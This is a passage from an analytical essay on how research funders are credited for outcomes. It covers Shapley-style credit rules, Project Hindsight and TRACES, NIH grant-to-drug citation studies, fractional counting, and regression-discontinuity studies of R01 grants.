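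Separating credit from choice is sound as long as nobody expects to be paid for credit. If a fund announces that it will divide its prizes by Shapley value, every applicant has a reason to maximise that value. In the example with A and B, a prize of $10 per unit would pay B $50 for duplicating A's project but only $40 for the separate one. Foundations that reward past grantees with new grants create a weaker version of the same incentive.

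Doron-Arad and Mossel describe a rule that avoids this problem by giving up additivity. It divides the value of what actually happened equally among everyone who could have contributed under any of the available options. A and B would each get half the total, so B would get 7 units for the separate project and only 5 for the duplicate. This gives B the right incentive, because B's share is fixed and B can gain only by raising the total. They compare the rule to a list of citations, which acknowledges earlier work without putting a number on each contribution. However, B gets 7 units for a project worth 4, while A gets 7 for a project worth 10. Someone who contributed almost nothing would get as much as someone who did nearly everything, and a fund that paid out this way would soon attract many minor contributors.

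## How far back in time should credit run?

Before the Shapley value or a competing method can divide credit, someone has to list the contributors, and for a piece of research that list could include work from a century ago. In the 1960s, two US government agencies tried to find out which research mattered by manually tracing the work behind finished innovations. The Defense Department's study gave almost no credit to basic science done without a practical purpose, whereas a study sponsored by the National Science Foundation (NSF) gave it most of the credit.

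### Twenty weapons and five civilian inventions

In 1965 the Defense Department was spending more than $1 billion a year on research in science and technology, and it set up Project Hindsight to learn how much of this work its weapons used. Raymond Isenson, an army colonel, directed the project and took responsibility for its final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering. The report covers 20 systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, two sea mines, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. The organisers wanted a sample of the main kinds of military equipment and, where they could, chose systems with a comparable predecessor.

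Teams made up mainly of the department's own scientists and engineers spent about three months on each system. They asked the engineers who had developed each component where its new ideas came from, then asked the people those engineers named, and so on until they reached the originator. They called each step back a "research event", meaning a novel idea and the work of testing it. In one such event, researchers at Johns Hopkins University worked out how to calculate a satellite's orbit from the shift in its radio frequency during a single pass overhead. The teams documented 710 events and classed 91 percent as technology and 9 percent as science. Isenson estimated that a more thorough search would have found two or three times as many.

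The best-known result comes from Sherwin and Isenson's *Project Hindsight*, published in *Science* in 1967. They reported that only 10 percent of the innovations behind the newer systems existed when engineers designed the older ones. They traced only 0.3 percent of the 710 events, or about two, to undirected science, meaning research intended to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem.

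This was awkward for the NSF, which exists largely to pay for undirected science. It commissioned its own study from the Illinois Institute of Technology, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). TRACES began with five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memories) and matrix isolation (a way of studying unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas). The researchers generally looked back about 50 years, though they traced a few lines of research to the 1850s. Their chart for ferrites starts with crystal chemistry in 1895.

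A separate team for each innovation sorted its events into three classes: "nonmission" research, which sought knowledge without special regard for its use; mission-oriented research, which sought information for a specific application; and development. Of 341 events, about 70 percent were nonmission research, 20 percent mission-oriented research and 10 percent development.

### How much the window explains

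The usual explanation for the disagreement is the look-back window. If a weapon's predecessor had used a cruder version of some technology, the Hindsight teams traced that technology back only as far as the predecessor's design. Otherwise they stopped at about 1945, although they accepted some scientific events from as early as 1935. According to the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, basic research directed at a known problem took a median of nine years to reach a weapon, but undirected research could take 20 years or more. The teams therefore missed much of the undirected research because they didn't look back far enough.

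Sherwin and Isenson said that their results did not cast doubt on the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. In the final report, Isenson added that if the teams had counted every use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations and Ohm's law, the total would have far exceeded the number of recent events.

But the window cannot account for the whole gap. In TRACES, 70 percent of the nonmission events and 38 percent of the mission-oriented ones took place more than 20 years before the innovation. If we exclude all of these, 21 nonmission events, about 12 mission-oriented events and at most 10 development events remain of every 100 original events. Nonmission research still gets roughly half the credit, compared with 0.3 percent for undirected science in Hindsight.

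The rest of the gap probably comes from which cases the two studies chose and how they defined basic science. An improved missile mostly refines devices that engineers already have, whereas the electron microscope was a new kind of instrument. Hindsight classed developing a new material for a particular function as technology, but a TRACES team could call similar work nonmission research if the people doing it had no particular product in mind.

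Both studies also gave every event the same weight. Isenson conceded that this was valid only within a single weapon system, where a hundred or more advances each made a tiny difference. He found that recent science had given engineers a fundamentally new way of doing something in only two cases, the thermal battery and solid-state devices such as the transistor. A count of events cannot show how much more the transistor mattered than, say, a better way of casting a rocket motor.

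Isenson nevertheless used the counts, along with median costs of about $60,000 for a scientific event and $45,000 for a technological one, to suggest that a department interested only in weapons might spend about a tenth as much on science as on weapons technology. This follows only if the events were about equally valuable and the department could keep using older science that others had paid for.

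### The funder at the end of the trail

Hindsight also assigned credit to funders. The Defense Department paid directly for 85 percent of the events, and defence contractors paid for another 9 percent. Yet the department provided only about $10 billion of the roughly $16 billion the country spent on such research between 1945 and 1963. Isenson concluded that the department could not rely on anyone else to produce the knowledge it needed.

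The design of the study made a result like this likely. Military research budgets were very small before 1940, so a search that goes back only to about 1945 leaves out most of the years before the department became a major funder. Starting from weapons has a similar effect, because research that civilian agencies and companies paid for is more likely to end up in civilian products.

A made-up example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose that a medical scanner goes on sale in 2000 and depends on six findings. A foundation paid for one in 1955, a science agency for two in 1968 and 1972, a defence ministry for two in 1985 and 1992, and a company for one in 1997. An improved scanner follows in 2015, after the company has paid for two further findings in 2005 and 2011. If every finding counts equally, the funders' shares are:

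| Starting point | Look-back | Foundation | Science agency | Defence ministry | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scanner | 20 years | 0% | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| First scanner | 50 years | 17% | 33% | 33% | 17% |
| Improved scanner | 20 years | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Improved scanner | 50 years | 0% | 29% | 29% | 43% |

The company can claim anything from a sixth of the credit to all of it. The foundation appears in only one row, although both scanners depend on what it paid for.

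Counterfactual impact needs no cut-off date, but it tends to shrink as a finding gets older, because other researchers have had longer to make the same discovery. Without the foundation, somebody else might have published the 1955 finding by 1960. The first scanner would then have arrived five years late if every later step had to wait for the one before, but on time if the science agency's researchers would not have needed the finding until 1968. Looking far back is therefore a good way to learn what knowledge an innovation rests on, but a poor way to learn what one old grant changed.

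A funder can also inflate its share by counting every result it helped to pay for. In the late 1970s, the NSF reported that over the previous 20 years it had supported, "wholly or in part", 50 percent of the significant advances in mathematics, 35 percent in earth sciences, 29 percent in astronomy and 12 percent in chemistry. It noted that these figures exceeded its share of basic research funding in each field. But these percentages are not comparable, because counting jointly funded advances in full raises a funder's share of the advances but not its share of the spending.

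### Heart and lung medicine

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps brought the method to medicine in a 1976 *Science* article. They asked physicians to choose the ten most important clinical advances in heart and lung medicine over the previous 30 years or so. With the help of consultants, they then worked out what doctors had needed to know before each advance was possible, and picked 529 key articles that had supplied this knowledge. Of these articles, 41 percent reported research that had no clinical aim at the time. Comroe and Dripps classed about 62 percent as basic research, but they used the term for any attempt to explain a mechanism, including studies with a clinical aim.

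Supporters of basic research have cited the article ever since. Speaking of Research, a group that supports animal research, published *In defense of "The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science"* (2010) in response to a critic from a panel discussion.

The main objection is that the result depends on who picks the key articles. In 2003, Jonathan Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the exercise for the intensive care of newborn babies and concluded that the method was not repeatable, reliable or valid. They traced citations instead and estimated that between 2 and 21 percent of the underlying research was basic. Computers can now trace citations across millions of papers. Newborn care is a different field, so these findings don't show that Comroe and Dripps were wrong about hearts and lungs. But the top of Grant's range is about ten times the bottom, which suggests that the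 citation method also depends heavily on the analyst's choices.

Hindsight did better on a small test of this kind. Two teams independently traced the Mark 46 torpedo, and one investigated almost 40 percent more events than the other. The longer list included about 90 percent of the events on the shorter one, and the funders' shares were essentially the same on both. Hand tracing can therefore be consistent when investigators share a strict definition and a cut-off date, although any error in those rules would have affected both teams' results.

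### The grants that led nowhere

All of these studies began with something that had worked, so they could not count the research that led nowhere. Investigators cannot calculate a rate of return from successes alone, however carefully they trace them. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of $1 million each, and ten of them lead to innovations worth $5 million each. An investigator who starts from the innovations will find ten grants that cost $10 million and produced $50 million, a return of five to one. But the funder spent $100 million and got back half of it. Another funder that made only those ten grants would look the same to the investigator.

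Project Hindsight was supposed to produce an index of value against cost, but never did. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering gave two reasons, both of which apply to most research. More than 80 percent of the events had been used in more than one weapon system, so the index would have had to divide the cost of each among many systems. Joint necessity was also a problem, because the hundred or more advances within a system improved it only in combination, which made it hard to say how much of the improvement was due to any one of them.

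Isenson acknowledged that his teams had no control group and had not studied failures, but he doubted that they could have defined a failure. He cited the Navaho missile, which never entered service but was among the most prolific sources of technology for later weapons. The example is a fair warning against dismissing a cancelled project too soon. But it does not remove the bias from studying only successes, because the teams found Navaho's contribution only by starting from weapons that worked.

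### Starting from the grant

The remedy is to start with a sample of grants and follow them forward. In the 1990s, Martin Buxton and Stephen Hanney of Brunel University developed a widely used scheme for this, the Payback framework. Investigators follow a project from the choice of topic through the research and its publications to any policies or products that draw on it, then to their use in practice and the final effects on health or the economy. Along the way, they look for five kinds of benefit: new knowledge, help for future research, better-informed policies and products, better health, and wider economic gains.

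Project Retrosight, which researchers at RAND Europe and Brunel published in 2011, applied the framework to 29 grants for heart and stroke research that funders in Australia, Canada and the UK had awarded between 1989 and 1993. The researchers selected grants at random within groups, aiming to include both high and low impact. They found that a minority of the projects accounted for most of the economic benefits, and that projects which produced more knowledge did not tend to have more effect outside research. Basic research had more academic impact than clinical research but less influence on health policy and practice.

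Retrosight avoids the worst fault of the earlier studies because its sample includes disappointing grants. But it looks back 15 to 20 years, about as far as Hindsight, so some benefits of the basic research may not have appeared yet. Simply averaging the 29 grants would also not give the return on a typical one, because the sample deliberately mixes high and low impact. Following grants forward does not prevent double counting either, since several funders could report the same treatment guideline as a benefit.

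### What case histories can show

The best argument for tracing by hand is that it shows how research comes to be used, which a count of papers or patents can miss. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering describes work on microwave tubes and miniature capacitors, done at many places and times, mostly by private companies under military contracts. The only names that kept recurring in the records belonged to a few staff at army, navy and air force laboratories. Isenson credited them with holding the work together and guiding it. Someone who counted the companies' patents would probably have overlooked them.

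The same interviews showed that several important scientific contributions came from researchers who had moved elsewhere and found new funding after their peers disagreed with their approach. Isenson took this as a reason for every field to have more than one source of funding. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it has the same bias as the counts, because the teams never looked for researchers who broke away, found new funding and turned out to be wrong.

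Later military studies have used case histories mainly to learn how to manage research. In *Enhancing Army Science and Technology*, Chait, Lyons and colleagues (2007) drew on Hindsight Revisited, a project that examined the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter, and the Stinger and Javelin missiles. They looked for the factors that helped each get from design to full-scale production. All four are successes, so a factor they share may be just as common among weapons the army cancelled.

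## Can credit be read from papers, patents and citations?

Bibliometric attribution assigns credit by following the records researchers create when they acknowledge a funder or cite earlier work. Tracing research by hand is slow, but a computer can follow these records for hundreds of thousands of grants. Unlike Hindsight and TRACES, this method can also start from every grant an agency made, including those that produced nothing useful.

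### From a grant number to a drug

In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017), Li, Azoulay and Sampat illustrate the method with a paper on protein structure that *Science* published in March 1990. A note at the end credits NIH grant AI-15706. "AI" stands for the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of the NIH. The number identifies a grant that Robert Sauer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), first received in 1979 and renewed several times. Acknowledgements rarely specify which renewal paid for the work, so the economists linked the paper to the most recent award in the five years before publication, which was a $1.2 million award from 1987.

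They then searched for patents that cite the paper and found one belonging to the biotechnology company Human Genome Sciences. This step is hard because patent applicants cite papers in no standard format and often get page numbers wrong. The economists wrote a program that accepts a match when four details agree, such as the first author, journal, volume and page numbers. The program was right on 90 percent of the 314 references that they also checked by hand, and most of its errors were missed papers rather than false matches.

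The last step connects patents to drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the Orange Book, which lists approved drugs and the patents that cover their ingredients, formulations and uses. A grant is indirectly linked to a drug if a listed patent cites a paper that acknowledges the grant. It is directly linked if the patent itself acknowledges the grant, as US law requires for inventions made with federal research money.

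Acknowledgements are not always honest. Scientists who want to renew a grant have a reason to credit it with papers that other sources funded, and the NIH does not systematically check. Li, Azoulay and Sampat doubt that this distorts their results much, since most US biomedical scientists have little funding from outside the NIH. That is a reasonable defence of a total for the whole NIH, but it gives less support to comparisons between two grants held by the same laboratory.

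### Counting a paper with several funders

Many papers acknowledge more than one funder, so an analyst must decide how to credit each one. Full counting gives every funder credit for the whole paper, while fractional counting divides the credit among them.

Suppose that a paper acknowledges three grants from a government agency, one from a foundation and one from a charity. The agency spent $800,000 on the work, the foundation $150,000 and the charity $50,000. The credit for this one paper could be any of the following:

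| Method | Agency | Foundation | Charity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting, by funder | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Full counting, by grant | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Fractional counting, by funder | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Fractional counting, by grant | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Fractional counting, by money | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 |

The choice of counting method also affects citation credit. If 12 patents cite the paper, full counting by funder gives each of the three funders 12 citations, or 36 in total, while fractional counting by funder gives each of them four.

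*Mathematical reflections on modified fractional counting* (2025) distinguishes measuring whether an institution took part in a paper from measuring how much it contributed. Full counting by funder is a reasonable way to measure participation. *Research Funding in the Middle East and North Africa* (2023) used it to learn which funders support research in the region. But a foreign agency may appear in the acknowledgements only because it paid a co-author abroad, so the study also examined papers without international co-authors separately.

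Adding up or averaging full counts can give misleading results. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, showed that full counting favours fields in which collaboration is common and collaborative papers attract more citations. They were writing about countries and research organisations, but their argument applies equally to funders. Suppose half the papers in a field have one funder and receive 5 citations each, while the other half have two funders and receive 15 each. The average paper receives 10 citations. Under full counting, the papers with two funders enter the average twice, so the average across all funders' records is (5 + 15 + 15)/3, or 11.7. The typical funder in this field then appears to back papers that are cited 17 percent more than average, which is impossible. A field where every paper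 has one funder gets no such bonus. Fractional counting brings the average back to 10, and Waltman and van Eck recommend it for any comparison between fields.

Fractional counting still needs a rule for dividing credit for a paper. When nine authors come from one university and one from another, Waltman and van Eck think it more reasonable to divide the credit between the universities 0.9 to 0.1 than equally. Counting by grant rather than by funder would follow the same reasoning, but an agency could then increase its share by splitting one award into three. Counting by money would avoid this, but acknowledgements rarely show how much of a grant went into a particular paper. No row of the table measures counterfactual impact, so the charity's share by money is 0.05 even if its grant was indispensable.

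### How much research lies behind a drug?

Li, Azoulay and Sampat followed 365,380 grants, almost every grant the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2007. Patents directly acknowledged 8.4 percent of the grants. Private-sector patents cited papers from 31 percent, so counting only the patents that grantees took out would miss most of the connections between NIH research and industry. Five percent of grants led to a paper cited by a patent on an approved drug, and less than 1 percent had a direct link to such a patent.

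These are full counts. The 31 percent amounts to 112,408 grants, which share 81,462 private-sector patents. Even if each grant were credited with only one patent, the total credited would exceed the number of patents by more than a third.

The study also bears on the argument between Hindsight and TRACES over basic research. Patents cited work from 35 percent of the grants that targeted a disease and 30 percent of those that did not. Grants for research on simple organisms did almost as well as those for research on more complex ones. This is better evidence than either older study provided, because the sample includes grants that no patent cited. But it measures only whether a patent cited a grant's work at all, so a grant behind a major drug counts the same as one behind a trivial patent.

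Cleary, Beierlein and colleagues (2018) used a much looser test in *Contribution of NIH funding to new drug approvals 2010–2016*. They searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for research on 210 new drugs and on the drugs' 151 known targets, the molecules in the body that the drugs act on. They found about 2.1 million papers, 29 percent of which the NIH had supported. For every one of the 210 drugs, the NIH had funded research on either the drug or its target. The related grants cost $115 billion between 2000 and 2016, and 89 percent of that money went to research that covered the targets without mentioning the drugs.

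A result of 100 percent was almost inevitable, because the target searches found an average of about 13,000 papers per target and the NIH had supported 30 percent of these papers. Cleary and colleagues defend the broad search by arguing that patent records favour applied work and miss much of the basic science, since an invention must be useful to be patented. They also regard new drugs as the product of a whole body of research, not of a few key discoveries. Both points are sensible, but a search this broad cannot separate the papers that helped to produce a drug from those that merely concern the same protein.

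Cleary, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals*, extended the count to 356 drugs approved from 2010 to 2019, this time excluding papers published after a drug's approval. They linked NIH research to all but two of the drugs, a laxative and a drug that binds metals in the body. The associated grants cost $187 billion.

They also estimated the cost per drug. After excluding outliers, the NIH had spent an average of $1.34 billion on research into a new target before the first drug for it reached the market. Since the average target has 2.85 approved drugs, they assigned $472 million to each drug. Adding $52 million for research on the drug itself and $75 million for trials of drugs that failed gives $599 million. Dividing the cost this way avoids counting the same spending more than once. But the result is an average, and one more drug for a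 known target could use the same findings at no extra cost.

Cleary and colleagues conclude that the NIH invested about as much in these drugs as industry did, and that the public should receive a comparable return. They assume that credit should be proportional to spending. If neither the research nor the companies' development work would have been worth anything without the other, the Shapley value would divide the credit equally, whatever each side had spent.

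Small changes in the rules have large effects on these totals. *Spending on Phased Clinical Development of Approved Drugs* reports $247 billion of NIH funding for drugs approved in the same decade, about a third more than the 2023 figure. Its total includes antimicrobial drugs, which the 2023 study left out, and research done after approval. Such research may help doctors use a drug but cannot have helped get it approved.

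Starting from grants makes the agency's contribution look far smaller. Schulthess, Bowen and colleagues (2022), in *The Relative Contributions of NIH and Private Sector Funding*, followed projects linked to 23,230 NIH grants awarded in 2000. They found 8,126 associated patents, 41 treatments that entered clinical trials and 18 that the FDA approved, or about one approval for every 1,300 grants. This is consistent with the finding that nearly every drug has NIH research behind it, because most of that research is general knowledge about drug targets and few projects lead directly to a product. Critics and supporters of the agency could therefore each cite an accurate figure that favors their view.

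### If the NIH had been 40 percent smaller

In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the NIH budget by about 40 percent. In *What if NIH funding had been 40% smaller?* (*Science*, September 2025), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Matt Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat asked which drugs had links to research that a past cut of this size would have eliminated. Clancy reproduces a summary in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*

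The NIH scores each application and generally funds them from best to worst until the money runs out. Azoulay and colleagues had the scores for 1980 to 2007, so they could identify which grants would have lost their funding under a smaller budget. They called these grants "at-risk". They assumed that every institute within the NIH would take the same 40 percent cut (Timmer, 2025, *Study: Planned budget cuts would hurt drug development badly*).

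They then examined the patents on 557 small-molecule drugs that the FDA approved from 2000 to 2023. These are drugs made of compact chemical compounds, often taken as pills. Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) gives the results as numbers of drugs:

| Link in the drug's patents | Any NIH funding | At-risk grants |
|---|---|---|
| Direct acknowledgement of a grant | 40 (7%) | 14 (3%) |
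| Citation of at least one paper the grants supported | 331 (59%) | 286 (51%) |

The drugs with direct links to at-risk grants include Cerdelga, a treatment for Gaucher disease. Those with only indirect links include Truvada, an HIV drug, and Gleevec, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia.

Most attention went to the 286 drugs, which are just over half the sample and 86 percent of the drugs whose patents cite any NIH-funded paper. The grants linked to them used only 40 percent of the money, but choosing grants at random could produce a similar figure. If we removed 40 percent of NIH-funded papers at random, a drug whose patents cite four such papers would have an 87 percent chance of citing at least one that we removed (1 − 0.6⁴) and a 97 percent chance of citing at least one that we kept (1 − 0.4⁴). Both parts of the budget could therefore be linked to almost all of the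 same drugs. So the figure does not show that the lowest-scoring grants were especially important, or that half the drugs in the sample would not exist without them.

Azoulay and colleagues recognised that a single citation is weak evidence, so they also counted the drugs for which at-risk grants had supported at least a quarter of the papers cited in the patents. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* reports that 65 drugs, or 11.7 percent, met this stricter test. Timmer puts the proportion at just over 35 percent for NIH funding of any kind.

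The threshold is stricter but still arbitrary. A drug whose patents cite four papers passes if one of them came from an at-risk grant, even if it was background reading. If the patents cite 100 papers, 20 from at-risk grants are not enough, even if one of those identified the target. Good Science Project writes that the 65 drugs "seem to depend substantially" on at-risk grants, but the test measures only what proportion of the cited papers came from those grants.

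The number of drugs linked to the NIH can therefore vary widely with the test used. *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs* looked at the same 356 drugs as the 2023 keyword study, and found patents from NIH-funded research for only 34 of the 313 that appeared in its patent sources.

| Test | Study | Drugs examined | Drugs with a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patent acknowledges NIH funding | Azoulay and colleagues | 557 | 7% |
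| NIH-funded research produced a patent on the drug | *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs* | 313 | 11% |
| The NIH supported at least a quarter of the papers cited | Azoulay and colleagues | 557 | about 35% |
| The NIH supported at least one paper cited | Azoulay and colleagues | 557 | 59% |
| The NIH supported a paper on the drug or its target | Cleary and colleagues (2023) | 356 | 99% |

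### Did the drug need the research?

The law requires patent applicants to disclose earlier work that bears on whether their invention is new, and a patent can become invalid if they do not. This gives them a reason to cite too much, including papers that did not influence them. Li, Azoulay and Sampat acknowledge this problem but note that applicants, rather than patent examiners, supply more than 90 percent of citations to papers, so the inventors probably knew of the work.

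The 2017 study used the references listed on a patent's front page, while the 2025 study used citations in the main text. Sampat is an author of both studies. In *Taking Stock*, a review of research on biomedical funding, he reports other economists' argument that citations in the text better reflect what inventors drew on. He calls the earlier linkage studies "descriptive accounting exercises" and writes that citation links still need more validation.

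Even a paper that inspired the inventors may not have been necessary, since another laboratory might soon have published the same finding. Some at-risk projects would have continued without their grants because the scientists would have found other money, although Timmer points out that no other funder of biomedical research is as large as the NIH. An agency with a permanently smaller budget might also have made smaller grants instead of fewer.

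Azoulay and colleagues warn that a citation does not mean that a drug "could never have been developed" without the research. In an interview for Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH*, Azoulay said that people should take the analysis seriously, even if not literally. That seems right. The study shows that drug developers know and cite work funded by lower-scoring NIH grants. This is a good reason not to assume that a deep cut would remove only useless research, but it does not show how many drugs would have been lost.

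It may also understate the NIH's contribution, because it follows only one step of citation. If a patent cites a paper that built on an earlier NIH discovery, the grant that funded that discovery gets no credit. Brian Druker, who developed Gleevec, told Fierce Biotech that the drug depended on the discovery of a cancer-causing protein called BCR-ABL. That discovery in turn needed methods for identifying chromosomes, mapping genes and cloning them, and there is no reason for a patent to cite all of this work.

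Following citations for more steps would recover some of the important research that a one-step search misses, but would also bring in research that hardly mattered. If a patent cites 20 papers and each paper cites 40 others, the second step reaches up to 800 papers and the third up to 32,000. Almost every large funder would appear somewhere among them, just as Isenson's teams could have traced every weapon to Newton. An analyst cannot determine from the records alone where to stop.

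### Who is missing from the records?

Bibliometric attribution favours funders that keep good records. The NIH asks its grantees to acknowledge their grants in a specific format, and PubMed has recorded these acknowledgements since the early 1980s. A foundation without such a rule may have supported many papers that no database links to it. Cleary and colleagues (2023) note that their figures leave out other agencies, other governments, universities and charities.

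Databases also omit funding information that authors supplied. *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024) checked 30 papers against their records in OpenAlex, a large research catalogue. Fourteen of the papers acknowledged funding, but OpenAlex listed all the funders for only seven of them. The sample is tiny and may not represent other regions, but an error rate near one-half would make most comparisons between small funders unreliable.

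Omitting a funder distorts credit more under fractional counting than under full counting. If the database omits the charity from the paper with three funders, full counting still gives the agency and the foundation one paper each. Fractional counting by funder raises each of their shares from a third to a half, so they receive credit for the charity's contribution.

Gaps also differ between fields. The Orange Book does not cover vaccines, gene therapies or medical devices. A better surgical technique may never lead to a patented product, so a funder of surgery research could save many lives and receive no credit from a count of patents. In drug development, universities may fail to report patents that arose from federal grants, which makes direct links look rarer than they are. Good Science Project notes that more than 90 percent of Orange Book patents acknowledge no government funding,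 although surveys of laboratory managers suggest that public research informs more than 40 percent of industrial research projects.

Authorship may become a less reliable record of who contributed what as AI systems do more of the work. Counting methods divide credit among the people and organisations named on a paper, and the company that paid to develop an AI system might not be named even if the system did much of the analysis and writing. In 2026 the Sloan Foundation gave Kyle Myers, a researcher at Harvard, $391,680 for a project on how to allocate scientific resources and credit as the use of AI grows.

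### Letting later citations divide the credit

Fractional counting usually divides credit for a paper equally among its authors, because the list of names doesn't show who did the important work. Shen and Barabási (2014), in *Collective credit allocation in science*, tried to infer each author's share from citations. Their algorithm gives an author more credit if later papers often cite the joint paper together with that author's other work.

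Suppose that Dana and Eli write a paper that five later papers cite. The algorithm first counts how many of those five also cite each related paper. It then multiplies this number by each author's equal share of the related paper. The joint paper counts as related to itself:

| Paper | Later papers citing it | Dana's credit | Eli's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana and Eli's joint paper | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
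| A paper by Dana alone | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A paper by Dana and a third author | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 7.5 | 2.5 |

Dana gets 75 percent of the credit for the joint paper and Eli gets 25 percent. The algorithm computes a total for each author i, cᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼsⱼ, where sⱼ is the number of later papers that cite both the joint paper and paper j, and Aᵢⱼ is the author's share of paper j. It then divides each total by the sum of the coauthors' totals, so the shares add up to one. If Eli goes on to publish well-known work on the subject, his share will rise, even though his contribution to the joint paper has not changed.

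Shen and Barabási tested the method on 63 multi-author papers that led to Nobel Prizes. In 51 of them (81 percent), it gave the most credit to the prizewinners. One failure was a 1985 paper on cooling atoms with lasers, for which Steven Chu shared the 1997 physics prize. The algorithm gave Arthur Ashkin 40 percent of the credit and Chu 24 percent, because papers that cited it often also cited Ashkin's earlier work. Chu received more credit than Ashkin when the calculation excluded anything published before the 1985 paper. In another failure, an astronomer who co-wrote two prize-winning papers but led neither received the most credit for both.

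Even a higher success rate on this test would not show that the algorithm identifies who did the work, because Nobel committees also judge reputation. The 1974 physics prize for the discovery of pulsars went to Antony Hewish, and many scientists think that Jocelyn Bell should have shared it. The algorithm gives Hewish 25 percent of the credit for the discovery paper and Bell 19 percent. If the scientific community undervalued Bell's contribution, the algorithm would reproduce the mistake. Shen and Barabási say that it measures perceived rather than actual contribution, and advise against using it alone. They also found that most laureates' shares rose after the prize, and that young scientists are at a disadvantage because citations take time to accumulate.

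The same calculation could divide credit among funders, but it would favour those that already dominate a field. Suppose a large agency pays for all of Dana's work, and a small foundation pays for Eli's half of the joint paper. The foundation would get a quarter of the credit, even if the paper could not have existed without its grant. Its share would fall whenever the agency funded another paper by Dana that scientists cited alongside the joint one.

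## What do quasi-experiments show about the effect of NIH grants?

Papers and patents record which grants a result drew on, but not what would have happened without those grants. The best way to find out would be to award grants at random and compare funded with unfunded applicants. Agencies rarely do this, so economists look for quasi-experiments, situations in which the rules happen to make who gets funded close to random. The NIH is a good place to look because it scores applications and then applies a cutoff.

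### How the NIH ranks applications

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) describes how the NIH awarded the R01, its standard grant for a research project, from 1980 to 2005. A study section, which is a committee of scientists in one field such as cell signalling, scored each application from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst). The NIH converted this score into a percentile, which ranked the application against others that the same committee had reviewed. Each NIH institute, such as the National Cancer Institute, then funded the applications assigned to it in order of percentile until its budget ran out. The worst percentile it funded was its payline.

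An application just above the payline is probably about as good as one just below it, but only the first gets a grant, worth more than $1 million. Near-miss studies compare how the two groups of applicants fare afterwards. Regression discontinuity studies use a wider range of scores. They estimate how the outcome changes with the score on each side of the payline and attribute any jump at the payline to the grant.

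Institutes sometimes depart from the ranking. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) cites a government audit which found that 13 percent of the R01 applications funded in 2003–2007 had scores worse than the payline. If institutes fund the most promising of the applications that missed the payline, comparing funded with unfunded applicants will exaggerate the effect of the money. Economists avoid this problem with a "fuzzy" regression discontinuity, which compares applicants on either side of the payline, whether or not they received a grant. Suppose that landing on the better side raises the chance of a grant from 10 to 90 percent, and that applicants on that side publish 0.8 more papers on average. Since only 80 percent of them owe a grant to their position, the effect of a grant is 0.8/0.8, or one paper.

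### One extra paper

*The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011), the best-known study of R01 grants, examined all R01 applications between 1980 and 2000, successful and unsuccessful. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent, which implies that a typical applicant would have published about 14 papers without it.

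Azoulay and colleagues counted an average of 7.3 papers that acknowledged each funded grant within five years, among grants within 25 places of an institute's payline. Comparing this count with the quasi-experimental estimates is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that bibliometric attribution credits a marginal grant with several times as many papers as the grant caused.

Jacob and Lefgren suggest that the effect is small because research funding is competitive, so a scientist who is refused an NIH grant can find the money elsewhere. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, compared junior scientists who narrowly won an R01, worth an average of $1.3 million over five years, with those who narrowly missed one. Among those who remained in the NIH system, the near misses received only $0.27 million less from the agency over the next five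 years than the narrow winners, and there was no significant difference in the five years after that. On these averages, the near misses made up about four-fifths of the missed grant from the NIH itself, presumably by applying again. Wang and colleagues found no difference in what the two groups received from the National Science Foundation.

This makes the extra paper look less expensive. If the unsuccessful applicants in Jacob and Lefgren's sample also recovered four-fifths of the money, the difference in funding was about $350,000, not $1.7 million. The study would then measure the effect of a delay and a modest loss of funding, and we would learn little from it about what a scientist could do without a grant.

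Comparing NIH applicants with each other also misses the effect on scientists who lose other funding to them. Suppose two equally good scientists would each publish 15 papers in five years with a grant and nine without one, and a foundation can afford to support only one of them. If the NIH funds the first, the foundation funds the second, and together they publish 30 papers. If the NIH rejects the first, the foundation funds the first instead of the second, and the total is 24. The NIH grant therefore adds six papers. But a study that follows only NIH applicants will find no effect if the second scientist never applied, because the first publishes 15 papers either way.

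Multiplying Jacob and Lefgren's estimate by the number of NIH grants would be a poor way to predict the effect of a large budget cut. An unsuccessful applicant can usually find other money because most other scientists still have their funding. If the NIH shrank by 40 percent, as in the 2025 study of at-risk grants, far more scientists would be competing for the remaining money.

### What happened to the near misses

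Wang and colleagues tested whether an early failure damages a career, using R01 applications from 1990 to 2005 by scientists who had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years. Before the decision, applicants who narrowly won funding and those who narrowly missed it did not differ significantly on any characteristic measured.

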